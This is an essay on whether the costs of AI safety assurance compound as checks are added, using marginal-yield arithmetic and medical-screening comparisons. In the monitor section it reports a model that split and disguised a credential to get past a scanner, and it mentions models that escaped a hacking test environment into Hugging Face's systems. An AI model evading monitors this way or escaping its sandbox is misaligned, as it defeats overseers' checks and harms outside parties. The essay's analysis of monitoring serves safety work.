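# Do the costs of AI safety assurance compound as new checks are added to old ones?

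## What safety assurance consists of and what it costs

Safety assurance is the work of finding out, and showing, whether an AI system is safe enough to train, use or release. Most of it happens at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of numbers until the output scores well, not by writing their behaviour line by line, so they have to observe a trained model to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. They also have to convince customers, insurers and governments, who cannot see inside the company, that the model is safe enough.

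Developers assure safety with a quickly growing list of checks. Each distinct check that runs alongside others is a layer, and nearly all layers are evaluations, red-teaming, monitors or audits.

### The four kinds of check

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model answers questions about laboratory work with viruses, and its score is a rough indication of how much it could help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the test among the outside evaluations that supplement the company's own. Other evaluations look for tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users when telling the truth would lower its score.

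Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. While preparing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained it to bring out its most dangerous abilities and see whether a malicious user could push it past the company's threshold for high capability in biology or hacking. Red-teaming and evaluation are not sharply distinct. OpenAI reserves the term "red-teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards, and uses "expert probing" for sessions in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks and report how much it helped them.

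A monitor is a system that tracks a model's activity during training or use and flags suspicious behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built that year after trouble with a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one episode, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner never received the whole string. Because each step could look harmless on its own, the new monitor reviews the entire sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user.

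In an audit, an outside party examines a developer's safety claims and practices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a small audit in which staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, work on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They judge how well the company's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task), and they can read selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. This differs from an ordinary evaluation, which assesses the model rather than the developer's testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as the programme's other three assessors.

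Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit more strictly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, as rigorous verification by third parties, against relevant standards and with deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Transluce itself uses the word "assessment" and says that its access falls short of an employee's. Developers also differ in how they use "audit". In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), "adversarial auditing" means stress-testing a model's alignment, which is closer to red-teaming.

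### When the checks happen

A developer trains a frontier model, has its own staff use it for a period, and then releases it for customers to use. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follow the same order, from sealed-off research environments, to alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, to protection against misuse at scale once the public has access.

During training, developers evaluate intermediate versions of the model and monitor the runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in which a model above a certain capability uses tools. The company also red-teams its own research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses before a model does.

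Internal use reveals failures that earlier tests missed. The long-running model that split the credential had already gone through OpenAI's evaluations, which had not captured this kind of behavior. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, added the monitor and then restored limited access.

Developers have traditionally done the most safety work in the weeks before release, when they run full evaluation suites, red-team the nearly finished model and bring in outside testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders often saw only this final version, although some of the worst risks arise months earlier, inside the company. After release, monitoring continues, and developers repeat evaluations when they change the model. For audits, which don't belong to a single stage, Brundage and colleagues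 propose combining periodic deep reviews of a company's governance with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, because a finding about a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What the checks cost

Computing is the easiest cost to see. An evaluation needs the model to produce output, often many times over, and frequently needs a second model to grade it. A monitor uses computing for as long as it watches. OpenAI estimates the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing monitored, a cost it says it will not bill to customers, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported. Outside examinations can be hungry as well. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test for hacking skill escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. METR, an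 organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated. The models had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and METR used AI to read them. The analysis took roughly $400,000 in credits for model use, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

Assurance also requires paying people to design the tests, play the attacker and answer the alarms. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This requires staff on call. Outside assessors cost money too, but the developer doesn't always cover the full cost. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, and some decline. Transluce takes no payment for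 its pilot, so OpenAI covers the computing and workspace while the nonprofit pays its own salaries. A developer's accounts therefore understate the total cost of assurance.

Delay may be the largest cost of safety assurance, though it never appears as a line in a budget. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Not all of that was due to assurance, because the company spent part of the time strengthening the barriers around its research systems, which is security engineering. It spent another part red-teaming those systems and extending the monitoring.

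False alarms also take time from people doing legitimate work. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models sometimes halts a session unnecessarily, and the user then has to inspect the session and restart it. OpenAI calls the monitor's first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

Lost performance differs from blocked use because the model itself becomes worse at something. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the period of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, proposes measuring this loss by how much extra computing the safer model needs to get back to the old score. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the loss is 100%. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of all tasks, the post puts the loss at 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as in the two-answer case, gives 30%.

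A developer pays roughly once per model for writing or adapting the evaluations, running them, red-teaming the model and delaying its release during this work. The total is much the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. The costs of monitoring, handling alarms, wrongly blocking uses and adding computing to make up for lost performance grow with use. More exactly, the cost of monitoring grows with coverage, meaning the number of models, training runs, conversations or agent actions the developer checks.

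*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* offers a rough guess that making InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on, and that most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A one-off cost like this is a smaller percentage of the cost of a larger model. The example is historical, though, and slightly understates the current burden, because developers now update their models often and increasingly pay such costs for each version rather than once per model.

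### The alignment tax

The cost of AI safety is usually discussed as the "alignment tax". Alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Wiktionary traces the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano said there might be a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what he wants and making it competent, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk.

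Christiano defines the alignment tax as a gap in capability. Later writers also count money and time, so the term now means the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls these development taxes, time-to-deployment taxes and performance taxes. The tax can in principle be anything from zero to the whole value of the system. On some measures it has been negative. For example, people preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because GPT-3 had not been trained to help them.

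Assurance is only one part of the alignment tax. Another part, often larger, is the work of getting the model to behave as intended: collecting human judgements, training on them, debugging, and doing the underlying research. For GPT-3, these steps and a final round of human evaluation took about nine months. With the tools already built, OpenAI later needed about three months for a comparable result. A developer with a flawless training method would still need evidence that it had worked, and free checks would not reduce the cost of training. A forecast of assurance costs therefore covers only part of the alignment tax.

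### More checks, a larger bill, a larger share

People who say that safety is becoming more expensive may mean that the number of checks, the total bill, or the assurance share is rising. The assurance share is assurance cost divided by total spending on developing and running AI. Invented figures for a single developer show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

| | Checks | Assurance cost | Total AI spending | Assurance share |
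|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| More checks, smaller bill | 15 | $40 million | $1 billion | 4% |
| More checks, larger bill, smaller share | 15 | $90 million | $2 billion | 4.5% |
| More checks, larger bill, larger share | 15 | $150 million | $2 billion | 7.5% |

The total bill for safety assurance can fall even as developers add checks, provided the unit cost (the cost of running one check once) falls fast enough. Even if the bill grows, it can shrink as a share of the business if the rest of the business grows faster, which is plausible in an industry expanding as quickly as AI.

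Assurance costs compound when they grow fast enough to raise assurance's share of total spending year after year. Even the 7.5% in the table does not meet that definition, because a share that rises once from 5% to 7.5% and stays there for ten years makes AI permanently more expensive without continuing to grow. A monitor whose overhead is a fixed percentage of the computing it watches does not compound either. If it watches a constant fraction of all activity, its cost may grow tenfold with use while its share of spending stays the same. The share can also rise without any new checks, for example when a developer extends an existing check from a tenth of its training runs to all of them. Whether costs compound depends on how fast unit cost, coverage and the number of layers together grow compared with total spending.

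### Substitutes and additions

The number of layers depends on whether a new check replaces old ones or is added to them. Suppose a hospital that has always X-rayed painful knees buys an MRI scanner, which also shows cartilage and ligaments. If doctors now send patients straight to the scanner, the MRI is a substitute, and the hospital can drop the X-ray or use it less. If they order the X-ray as before and then the MRI as well, the MRI is additive. The same scanner can be either, depending on how doctors order tests. Even a very cheap test raises the bill when doctors use it on top of all the others.

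AI developers have both added new checks to existing ones and substituted one check for another. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to internal safety work and outside regulation, not a replacement for either, and they expect some of its cost to remain however much of it auditors automate. With gpt-oss, however, the hostile retraining took so many resources that OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment.

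Frontier developers have been adding checks for only a few years, too short a time to show whether new checks mostly add to old ones or replace them in the long run. Health care has decades of data on what happens when new tests and treatments are added to old ones, including economists' estimates of how much of the growth in medical spending comes from technology. As in AI assurance, the people who order a test often do not pay for it, and they may be blamed for missing a danger but are seldom blamed for ordering an unnecessary test. The comparison is weaker on price, because a scan needs a machine, a room and a technician, while much of AI assurance is software, whose unit cost can fall much faster.

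## How to calculate the value and cost of one more check

A developer deciding whether to add another evaluation needs to know its marginal yield, which is the number of failures it would catch that earlier checks missed. This is usually much lower than the number it would catch on its own, because the earlier checks have already found most of those failures.

### Marginal yield

In an invented example, a model has 100 distinct failures, such as questions that get it to give dangerous instructions or situations in which it deceives its user. The developer has three checks. Each costs $1 million and would catch 80 of the failures if used alone.

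Suppose the checks miss failures independently, so one check missing a failure doesn't change the chance that another will miss it. The first check catches 80 failures and leaves 20. The second catches 80% of those 20, which is 16. The third catches 80% of the remaining four, or 3.2 on average across many such models. All three checks cost the same, but the cost per failure found rises from $12,500 for the first to $62,500 for the second and $312,500 for the third.

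A manager choosing between two checks and three would pay $312,500 for each additional failure the third check catches. A manager who looked only at the average would miss this, because the three checks together catch 99.2 failures for $3 million, and the total looks reasonable at about $30,000 per failure.

### Shared blind spots

The assumption that checks are independent often fails. A shared blind spot is a kind of failure that several checks all miss, so adding more of them does not help. In a modified version of the example, 10 of the 100 failures are invisible to all three checks. Each check still catches 80 failures when used alone, but all 80 are among the 90 visible ones, so it catches eight in nine of those. The first check still leaves 20 failures, but 10 of them are invisible.

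| | Caught, if misses are independent | Cost per failure | Caught, if 10 failures are invisible | Cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 80 | $12,500 | 80 | $12,500 |
| Second check | 16 | $62,500 | 8.9 | $112,500 |
| Third check | 3.2 | $312,500 | 1.0 | $1,012,500 |
| Failures still missed | 0.8 | | 10.1 | |

A fourth check of the same kind would catch about a ninth of a failure, at a cost of roughly $9 million per failure caught. Ten failures would remain no matter how many more of these checks the developer bought. Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because each one scores 80% in both versions of the example.

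The model that got a credential past OpenAI's scanner by splitting it in two exploited this kind of blind spot. A second or third scanner built the same way would also have missed the credential, but OpenAI's new monitor could catch it because it reviews whole sessions.

In the invented example, suppose the developer has two checks in place and another $1 million to spend. A perfected version of the same check, which catches every visible failure, would find only the 1.1 visible failures that remain. A mediocre check of a different kind, which catches 30% of visible and invisible failures alike, would find 3.3 of the 11.1 failures remaining, at $300,000 each. Tested alone, the mediocre check would catch 30 failures to the perfected check's 90, but it finds about three times as many when added to the existing two. The example therefore supports adding different kinds of checks more than it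 supports adding more checks.

### False alarms add up

Each check also flags some harmless activity. Suppose each of the three wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, again independently, and any one alarm stops a session. Out of a million harmless sessions, the first check stops 10,000, the second another 9,900 and the third another 9,801. The total is 29,701, or just under 3%. Twenty such checks would stop about 18% of harmless sessions.

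Each check catches four-fifths fewer new failures than the one before it but raises only 1% fewer new false alarms, so the added alarms become less and less worth investigating. If the 100 failures each occur in a different one of the million sessions, staff who investigate the first check's alarms find a real failure in about one of every 126. For the alarms that the third check adds, it is about one in 3,000.

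The developer could instead stop a session only when at least two of the three checks flag it. That would cut false alarms to about 300 per million, but the checks would catch only about 90 of the 100 failures instead of 99, assuming their misses are independent.

Real false alarms overlap, so the sum is smaller. Bowel cancer screening gives good evidence of this because people repeat the same test for decades. A laboratory checks their stool samples for hidden blood, and anyone with a positive result has the bowel examined. Haug and Coupé (2020), in *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, modelled a test that wrongly flags 2% of healthy people each time. If everyone took it yearly from age 50 to 74, about 26% would have at least one false alarm. When Haug and Coupé assumed that people with an earlier clean result were less likely to have a false alarm, the figure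 fell to about 15%.

There is reason to expect false alarms to fall repeatedly on the same people. *High test positivity and low positive predictive value for colorectal cancer* followed people in England's screening programme whose positive result had led to an examination that found nothing serious. At their next test, 11.3% were positive again, compared with 1.3% of people whose earlier test had been negative. Some people tend to test positive. AI monitors probably also flag some users repeatedly, such as a security researcher whose legitimate work looks like hacking. This overlap reduces the number of users interrupted, but those users are interrupted more often.

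### The sixth stool test

The best-known calculation of marginal yield also concerns bowel cancer. In 1975 the American Cancer Society was recommending six stool tests in sequence. The test used guaiac, a tree resin that changes colour when blood is present. *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?* (Neuhauser and Lewicki, 1975) calculated what each test contributed. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) sets out their method step by step.

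They took a population of 10,000 people, 72 of whom had bowel cancer. They assumed that one test finds 11 of every 12 cancers and that repeat tests are independent, so a cancer missed once still has an 11 in 12 chance of being found the next time. The test wrongly flags 3% of people. Everyone who tests positive has a barium enema, an X-ray examination of the bowel, and takes no further stool tests, so each round involves fewer people and costs less than the one before. Baker's figures are as follows.

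| Test | Extra cancers found | Cost of this test | Cost per extra cancer | Average cost per cancer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 5.5 | $30,206 | $5,492 | $1,507 |
| 3 | 0.458 | $22,527 | $49,150 | $1,811 |
| 4 | 0.038 | $17,934 | $469,545 | $2,059 |
| 5 | 0.003 | $15,038 | $4.7 million | $2,267 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | $12,494 | $47.1 million | $2,441 |

Six tests cost an average of about $2,400 per cancer found, but the sixth test costs $47 million for each additional cancer it finds. For one person being screened, Baker restates this as paying an expected $1.25 for the sixth test to lower the risk of an undetected cancer by about 1 in 38 million. Baker reports that the American Cancer Society reduced its recommended number of tests after the article came out.

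Analysts still confuse the average cost of a set of checks with the cost of adding one more. In *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005) reanalysed an Australian study that had compared screening programmes only by their average costs. One programme, which combined a barium enema every three years with a yearly stool test, cost an average of about A$60,500 per year of life gained. This was below the study's ceiling of roughly A$65,400. But the enemas alone produced most of the benefit. Adding the yearly stool test cost A$117 million and gained 836 years of life, or about A$140,000 per year gained, more than twice the ceiling.

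### Why the $47 million figure is unreliable

Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed the result in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, subtitled "$47 Million that never was". In *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, Gatsonis (1990) thought it was time to move on to new grounds.

The most damaging assumption is that a single test finds 11 of every 12 cancers. Eddy (1981), in *Screening for Colon Cancer*, a report for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why doctors collected six samples. Tumours bleed on and off, and the blood mixes unevenly into the stool, so one smear can easily miss it. Patients therefore took two samples a day for three days. The six smears together made up one test, and nobody expected the first to be enough on its own.

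Eddy also describes the work of David Greegor, an Ohio physician who promoted this routine. In 1971 Greegor reported 12 cancers in people without symptoms, 11 of whom had tested positive. That fraction matches Neuhauser and Lewicki's figure, which suggests but does not prove that they took it from him. If they did, they used the detection rate for all six smears together as the rate for each one.

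Suppose that six independent smears together find 11 of 12 cancers. Each smear then finds about 34% of the cancers still undetected, rather than 92%. Of the 72 cancers in the population, the sixth smear finds about three. If that smear still costs $12,494, the correction lowers the cost per extra cancer found from $47 million to roughly $4,000.

Other studies support a lower figure for single samples. At 13 US veterans' hospitals, a test of one sample in the doctor's office missed 95% of potentially cancerous growths, according to FDAnews' *Study Says Common Colorectal Screening Test Often Fails* (2005). A six-sample test at home did better but also missed many. Those figures include growths that had not yet become cancer, so they don't directly give a rate for cancers. *Immunological detection of occult blood in bowel cancer patients* examined people with known cancers, using a more modern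 kind of blood test. The share of patients whose samples were all negative fell to zero when each patient gave six samples.

Neuhauser and Lewicki's other assumption, independence, is doubtful too, but that error works in the opposite direction. Growths on the right side of the colon are often flat, and doctors think that flat growths bleed less. A growth that hardly bleeds this year will probably hardly bleed next year. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* warns that its model, which treats yearly tests as independent, may therefore overestimate the value of repeating them. Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Adenoma location, size, and morphology are risk factors for FOBT false-negative results*, studied 342 hospital patients with advanced adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The location, size and shape of a growth all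 helped to predict whether the stool test would miss it. This is a shared blind spot in the strict sense, because repeating the test cannot detect a growth that does not bleed.

The $47 million figure understates the value of the later smears because it credits the first with too much, and overstates their value because it ignores growths that don't bleed. Nobody can know the true cost without measuring both effects. The general point about diminishing returns still holds, but the figure should not be used as evidence of how quickly returns fall. AI developers can also credit a single check with too much. If an evaluation catches 90% of known failures when it asks each question in 50 different ways, that rate belongs to the whole procedure and is a poor guide to what asking a question once would catch.

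A different kind of test can find failures that repeating the same test would miss. *A comparison of an immunological faecal occult blood test Fecatwin sensitive/FECA EIA* compared an immunological test, which uses antibodies to detect human blood, with a guaiac test in the same screened population. Both tests found three cancers, and the immunological test found two more that the guaiac test missed. Each test found adenomas that the other missed, 15 for the guaiac test and 12 for the immunological one. But the immunological test alone flagged 49 people in whom doctors found no cause of bleeding, compared with four for the guaiac test alone. There were too few cancers to support a firm rate, but the results fit the arithmetic, which predicts that a different check will find different failures and raise different false alarms.

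A developer can measure how far its own checks overlap. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that the results of repeated tests show whether the tests are independent, provided a separate and more reliable method can establish the truth in each case. For AI, this could mean planting 100 known failures and running every check on all of them. Two independent checks that each miss 20% should have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, they share a blind spot. Developers can only plant failures they have thought of, so the planted set will leave out any type nobody has anticipated, and the checks probably won't cover it either.

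### When to stop adding checks

Economists' rule is to add tests as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. Cameron's *Economic Evaluation of Health Technology* applies this rule to a simplified version of the stool test. Out of 100,000 people, 720 have cancer. Each test finds 90% of the remaining cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people, and finding a cancer early is worth $100,000. The second test finds about 65 cancers, worth $6.5 million, and costs $1.7 million. The third finds about 6.5, worth $648,000, but costs $1.4 million, so the programme should stop at two tests.

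Nearly all of that money is spent on false alarms. The second round of stool tests costs only $100,000, at $1 per person, but the follow-up examinations cost $1.6 million. The costs of AI monitoring could be split the same way if the monitor is a cheap program and people have to investigate what it flags. The cost of running a check can then be much lower than its total cost.

The value of one more check also depends on how much a caught failure is worth, which for AI could be far more than $100,000. Raising the value of catching a cancer in Cameron's example a hundredfold, to $10 million, would justify running four tests instead of two. The increase is this small because the cost per extra cancer found rises about eightfold with each added test. Very high stakes are therefore a weak reason to keep repeating the same check and a better reason to look for new kinds, whose yield has not yet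 fallen.

### From one check to the whole bill

Falling marginal yield does not by itself make assurance costs compound. In the three-check example, the price of each extra failure caught rises fivefold with every check, but the bill rises by the same $1 million each time. To see how the bill grows, multiply three quantities:

**Assurance cost = number of layers × unit cost × coverage**

Suppose a developer runs 10 monitors on a million sessions each, at one cent per session. The bill is $100,000. A year later it runs 12 monitors on 1.5 million sessions each, and the price has fallen to 0.7 cents. The bill is now $126,000, an increase of 26%, even though each monitor costs 30% less per session.

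The assurance share rises only if this product grows faster than total AI spending. If the developer's spending grew by 50% in the same year, the share fell by 16%, for example from 5% to 4.2%. If spending grew by 10%, the share rose from 5% to about 5.7%. For small changes, you can add the yearly growth rates of layers, unit cost and coverage, counting a fall in unit cost as negative growth, and compare the sum with the growth rate of spending.

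The formula treats all layers as alike, but they differ. A developer with a cheap monitor on every session and an expensive audit once a year should multiply unit cost by coverage for each layer separately and add up the results. The unit cost should also include the time people spend on false alarms and part of the cost of building the check.

When a developer checks a constant fraction of all activity, coverage grows roughly in step with total spending, so the two cancel out in the share of spending that goes to checks. That share then rises only if the number of layers grows faster than the unit cost falls. If the number of layers grows by 10% a year, a 10% annual fall in unit cost is just enough to keep the share from rising.

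The number of checks a growing developer needs depends largely on how many failures its existing kinds of check cannot detect. Suppose that the number of failures grows from 100 to 1,000, and that the developer wants to miss no more of them than before. With three independent checks that each catch 80% of failures, it used to miss 0.8 and would now miss eight. Two more checks of the same quality reduce this to about 0.3, which is below the old level. But if these checks cannot detect a tenth of all failures, the developer now misses at least 100, and adding more of the same checks would increase costs without catching any of those. It has to keep inventing new kinds of check, and it cannot know in advance how many it will need.

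### What makes the costs multiply

The work of testing can multiply even if a developer adds no new checks. Suppose a developer runs 10 evaluations once each before its yearly release. If it starts releasing a new version every month and tests each one, it runs 120 evaluations a year. If it also runs each evaluation five times, the total is 600. In the formula, coverage has grown sixtyfold, while the number of layers and the unit cost have stayed the same.

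Retesting adds little information when a new version of a model differs little from the last, because most results will be the same. But developers cannot tell from the model's parameters which results have changed. Further training meant to fix one behaviour can alter another, so a developer that skips tests it expects to be redundant may miss a change.

Developers repeat runs because a model can respond differently to the same input, so one clean result is weak evidence against a rare failure. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and about 30,000 if the failure is ten times rarer. Halving the margin of error around a measured failure rate takes four times as many runs. As with the smears, repetition reduces only errors due to chance. If the program that grades the answers cannot detect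 a certain kind of deception, it will miss it in all 30,000 runs.

Checks can fail, so they need checking too. Staff compare an automated grader's verdicts with those of human experts, red-teamers look for ways past a monitor, and outsiders such as Transluce examine whether a company's tests would catch what they are meant to catch. The total cost is usually limited, even if these checks are checked in turn. If each level of checking costs 20% as much as the one below it, the total approaches but never exceeds 1.25 times the cost of the original check. Checking becomes unaffordable only if each level costs about as much as the one below. That could happen where a monitor is cheap to run but only an expert can tell whether it was right, which is a good reason to have experts review only a small sample of its verdicts. A cascade saves money in the same way, because a cheap check passes only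 suspect cases to a more expensive one.

Moving from yearly to monthly releases raises annual testing costs only once. For such practices to keep raising assurance's share of total spending, developers would have to keep increasing how often they release versions or how many times they repeat tests, fast enough to outweigh both the growth in total spending and the fall in the price of a run.

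## Whether new medical technology replaces old technology or adds to it

Health care spending in the United States compounded for four decades, rising from about 5% of GDP (the country's total output) in 1965 to nearly 15% in 2005, because spending per person grew by about 4.9% a year after inflation while output per person grew by 2.1%. These figures come from *Technological Change and the Growth of Health Care Spending* (Baker, 2008), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on spending. Doctors gained many new tests and treatments in those years. If most of these had replaced older ones at a similar price, they would have added little to spending, so economists have tried to estimate how much they did add.

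### Technology's share of the growth

Economists usually estimate technology's contribution to the growth of health spending by subtraction, because nobody can list every new drug, device and operation and add up their effects. They calculate how much spending would have grown anyway because of an aging population, rising incomes, more generous insurance and medical prices that rose faster than other prices. They attribute the rest, called the residual, to technology. *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler, 2022) traces the idea to the economist Robert Solow, who estimated technology's contribution to the growth of the whole economy the same way.

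This example uses round numbers close to the American record. Spending per person grows by 5% a year. Medical prices rise 1% a year faster than other prices, which adds only 0.9 percentage points because people use a little less care when it costs more. The share of the bill that patients pay falls by 3% a year, which adds 0.3 points because they use a little more care. Both adjustments use a result that Smith and colleagues take from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, in which people used about 1% less care when their price rose by 10%. Ageing adds 0.2 points. Income and technology together account for the remaining 3.6 points.

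The split between income and technology depends on how strongly people's health spending responds to their income, which economists disagree about. The CBO's Baker reports that comparisons of richer and poorer people within the United States suggest that a 10% rise in income raises health spending by 2–4%. Comparisons between countries suggest 10% or more. Suppose incomes grow by 2% a year. If a 10% rise in income raises spending by 3%, income contributes 0.6 points of spending growth, leaving 3.0 points for technology, or 60% of all growth. If it raises spending by 10%, income contributes 2.0 points, leaving 1.6 for technology, or 32%. Changing only the assumed response to income nearly halves technology's estimated share.

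Published estimates vary accordingly. Baker reviewed three earlier studies, which attributed between 38% and more than 65% of long-term growth in health spending to technology, and settled on about half. Smith, Newhouse and Freeland (2009) gave a lower range, 27–48% of growth since 1960, and stressed that rising incomes and more generous insurance had themselves driven technological change. In the newest estimate, Smith and Newhouse (2026, *Health-Care Spending Growth Has Slowed*) attribute 35% of US growth from 1970 to 2019 to technology and 43% to income. In 19 other rich countries, the figures are 21% and 57%.

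The residual can overstate technology's role because it contains everything economists failed to measure, which can include waste, hospitals' market power and changes in how doctors organise care. It is also broader than the word "technology" suggests, since Baker counts giving an existing treatment to new kinds of patient as technological change. In terms of the growth formula for AI assurance, the residual mixes the number of layers with coverage, so "about half" doesn't mean that half of the growth came from adding new treatments to old ones. The residual is also a net figure. If one new drug saves $1 billion and another adds $3 billion, only the $2 billion difference appears.

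### A count of innovations, condition by condition

Dunn, Fernando and Liebman (2023), in *A Direct Measure of Medical Innovation on Health Care Spending*, measured innovation directly, if crudely, instead of inferring it from the residual. They divided US health spending into 260 conditions, such as diabetes and hepatitis. For each condition they counted the cost-effectiveness studies published over the previous five years, drawing on 4,766 studies in all. Researchers tend to write such a study when a new treatment arrives or when doctors try an old one on different patients, so a high count suggests a lot of innovation. Dunn and colleagues then compared spending growth across conditions over the same years. Anything that raises spending on all conditions alike, such as higher incomes or hospital mergers, does not affect this comparison.

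Spending per person grew by an average of 8.9% over five years for conditions with no studies and about 14% for conditions with at least one. Dunn and colleagues estimate from this pattern that innovation caused about 18% of spending growth between 2000 and 2015, with a range of 13–32% depending on the statistical model.

Dunn and colleagues think 18% is probably too low. The comparison leaves out technology that improves care for many conditions at once, such as a better scanner, just as it leaves out the mergers. But the figure could also be too high, because researchers may choose to study conditions on which spending is already rising. When Dunn and colleagues adjusted for each condition's earlier growth and some other differences, the estimate fell to 13%. Spending on conditions with more than five studies also grew no faster than spending on those with one to five, which is odd if more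 studies mean more innovation. Technology has raised medical spending on balance, and it probably accounts for between a fifth and a half of the growth.

These totals do not show how a particular technology raises spending. Dunn and colleagues examined whether innovation mainly increased the number of patients treated or the cost of treating each one, and found no general pattern.

### Which technologies cost the most for what they achieve

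*Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care* (Chandra and Skinner, 2011) sorts medical technologies by how much their benefit varies from patient to patient.

| Type | Examples | Who benefits | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Home run" | Antibiotics, aspirin for heart disease, HIV drugs | Nearly everyone who receives it | Often small; sometimes large, but with little overuse |
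| Effective for some | Angioplasty, stents | Some patients greatly, others hardly at all | Grows as doctors extend it to patients who gain little |
| Grey area | Some knee surgery, intensive care for the chronically ill | Uncertain, perhaps nobody | Grows with little health in return |

Angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked heart artery with a tiny balloon, greatly improves survival when done within 24 hours of a heart attack. It does not extend the lives of patients with stable heart disease, so whether it is good value depends on which patients receive it. The knee surgery in the table is an operation for arthritis, which American surgeons were performing about 650,000 times a year at more than $5,000 each. Researchers compared it with a sham operation and found that it had no medical value. *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care* (2011), a National Bureau of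 Economic Research summary of Chandra and Skinner's paper, gives both examples.

Chandra and Skinner applied their scheme to heart disease between 1980 and 2000. They credit healthier habits with 44% of the fall in deaths, cheap "home runs" such as aspirin with 22%, treatments that work for some patients with 12%, and grey-area treatments with perhaps 10%. The first two kinds of treatment seem to have added only modestly to costs, which suggests that grey-area treatments added more. This inference also rests on what is left over, so it deserves the same caution as the residual. The average cost of saving one more year of life tripled, to nearly $250,000, even over a period when cheap and effective drugs were spreading fast.

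A treatment can also spread from good uses to poor ones. Neumann and Weinstein (1991), in *The Diffusion of New Technology*, compare this to the Peter Principle, the joke that employees are promoted until they reach a job they cannot do. An early analysis of dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, found it reasonable value for money but considered only relatively young and otherwise healthy patients. Doctors later extended it to older and sicker people, for whom each year of life gained costs much more. In the 1980s doctors did not consider diabetics eligible, but two decades later nearly half of all dialysis patients had diabetes. The same could happen with an AI evaluation if a developer wrote it for its most capable model and then ran it on every small model too.

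### Angioplasty and bypass surgery

Before angioplasty arrived around 1980, patients with badly blocked heart arteries had bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a piece of vein or artery around the blockage. Patients with milder disease took medicines. Angioplasty looked like an obvious substitute for bypass surgery because it needs only a small cut and costs less.

Cutler and Huckman (2003), in *Technological development and medical productivity*, tracked angioplasty and bypass surgery in New York State's hospital records from 1982 to 2000. For most of that time angioplasty, the cheaper procedure, did not displace bypass surgery. Both became more common until 1997, and up to 1993 bypass surgery tended to grow faster in the counties where angioplasty grew fastest. Many angioplasty patients had mild disease and would otherwise have received only medicines. Cutler and Huckman call this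 treatment expansion, and they use the term treatment substitution for cases where a patient has the new procedure instead of the old one.

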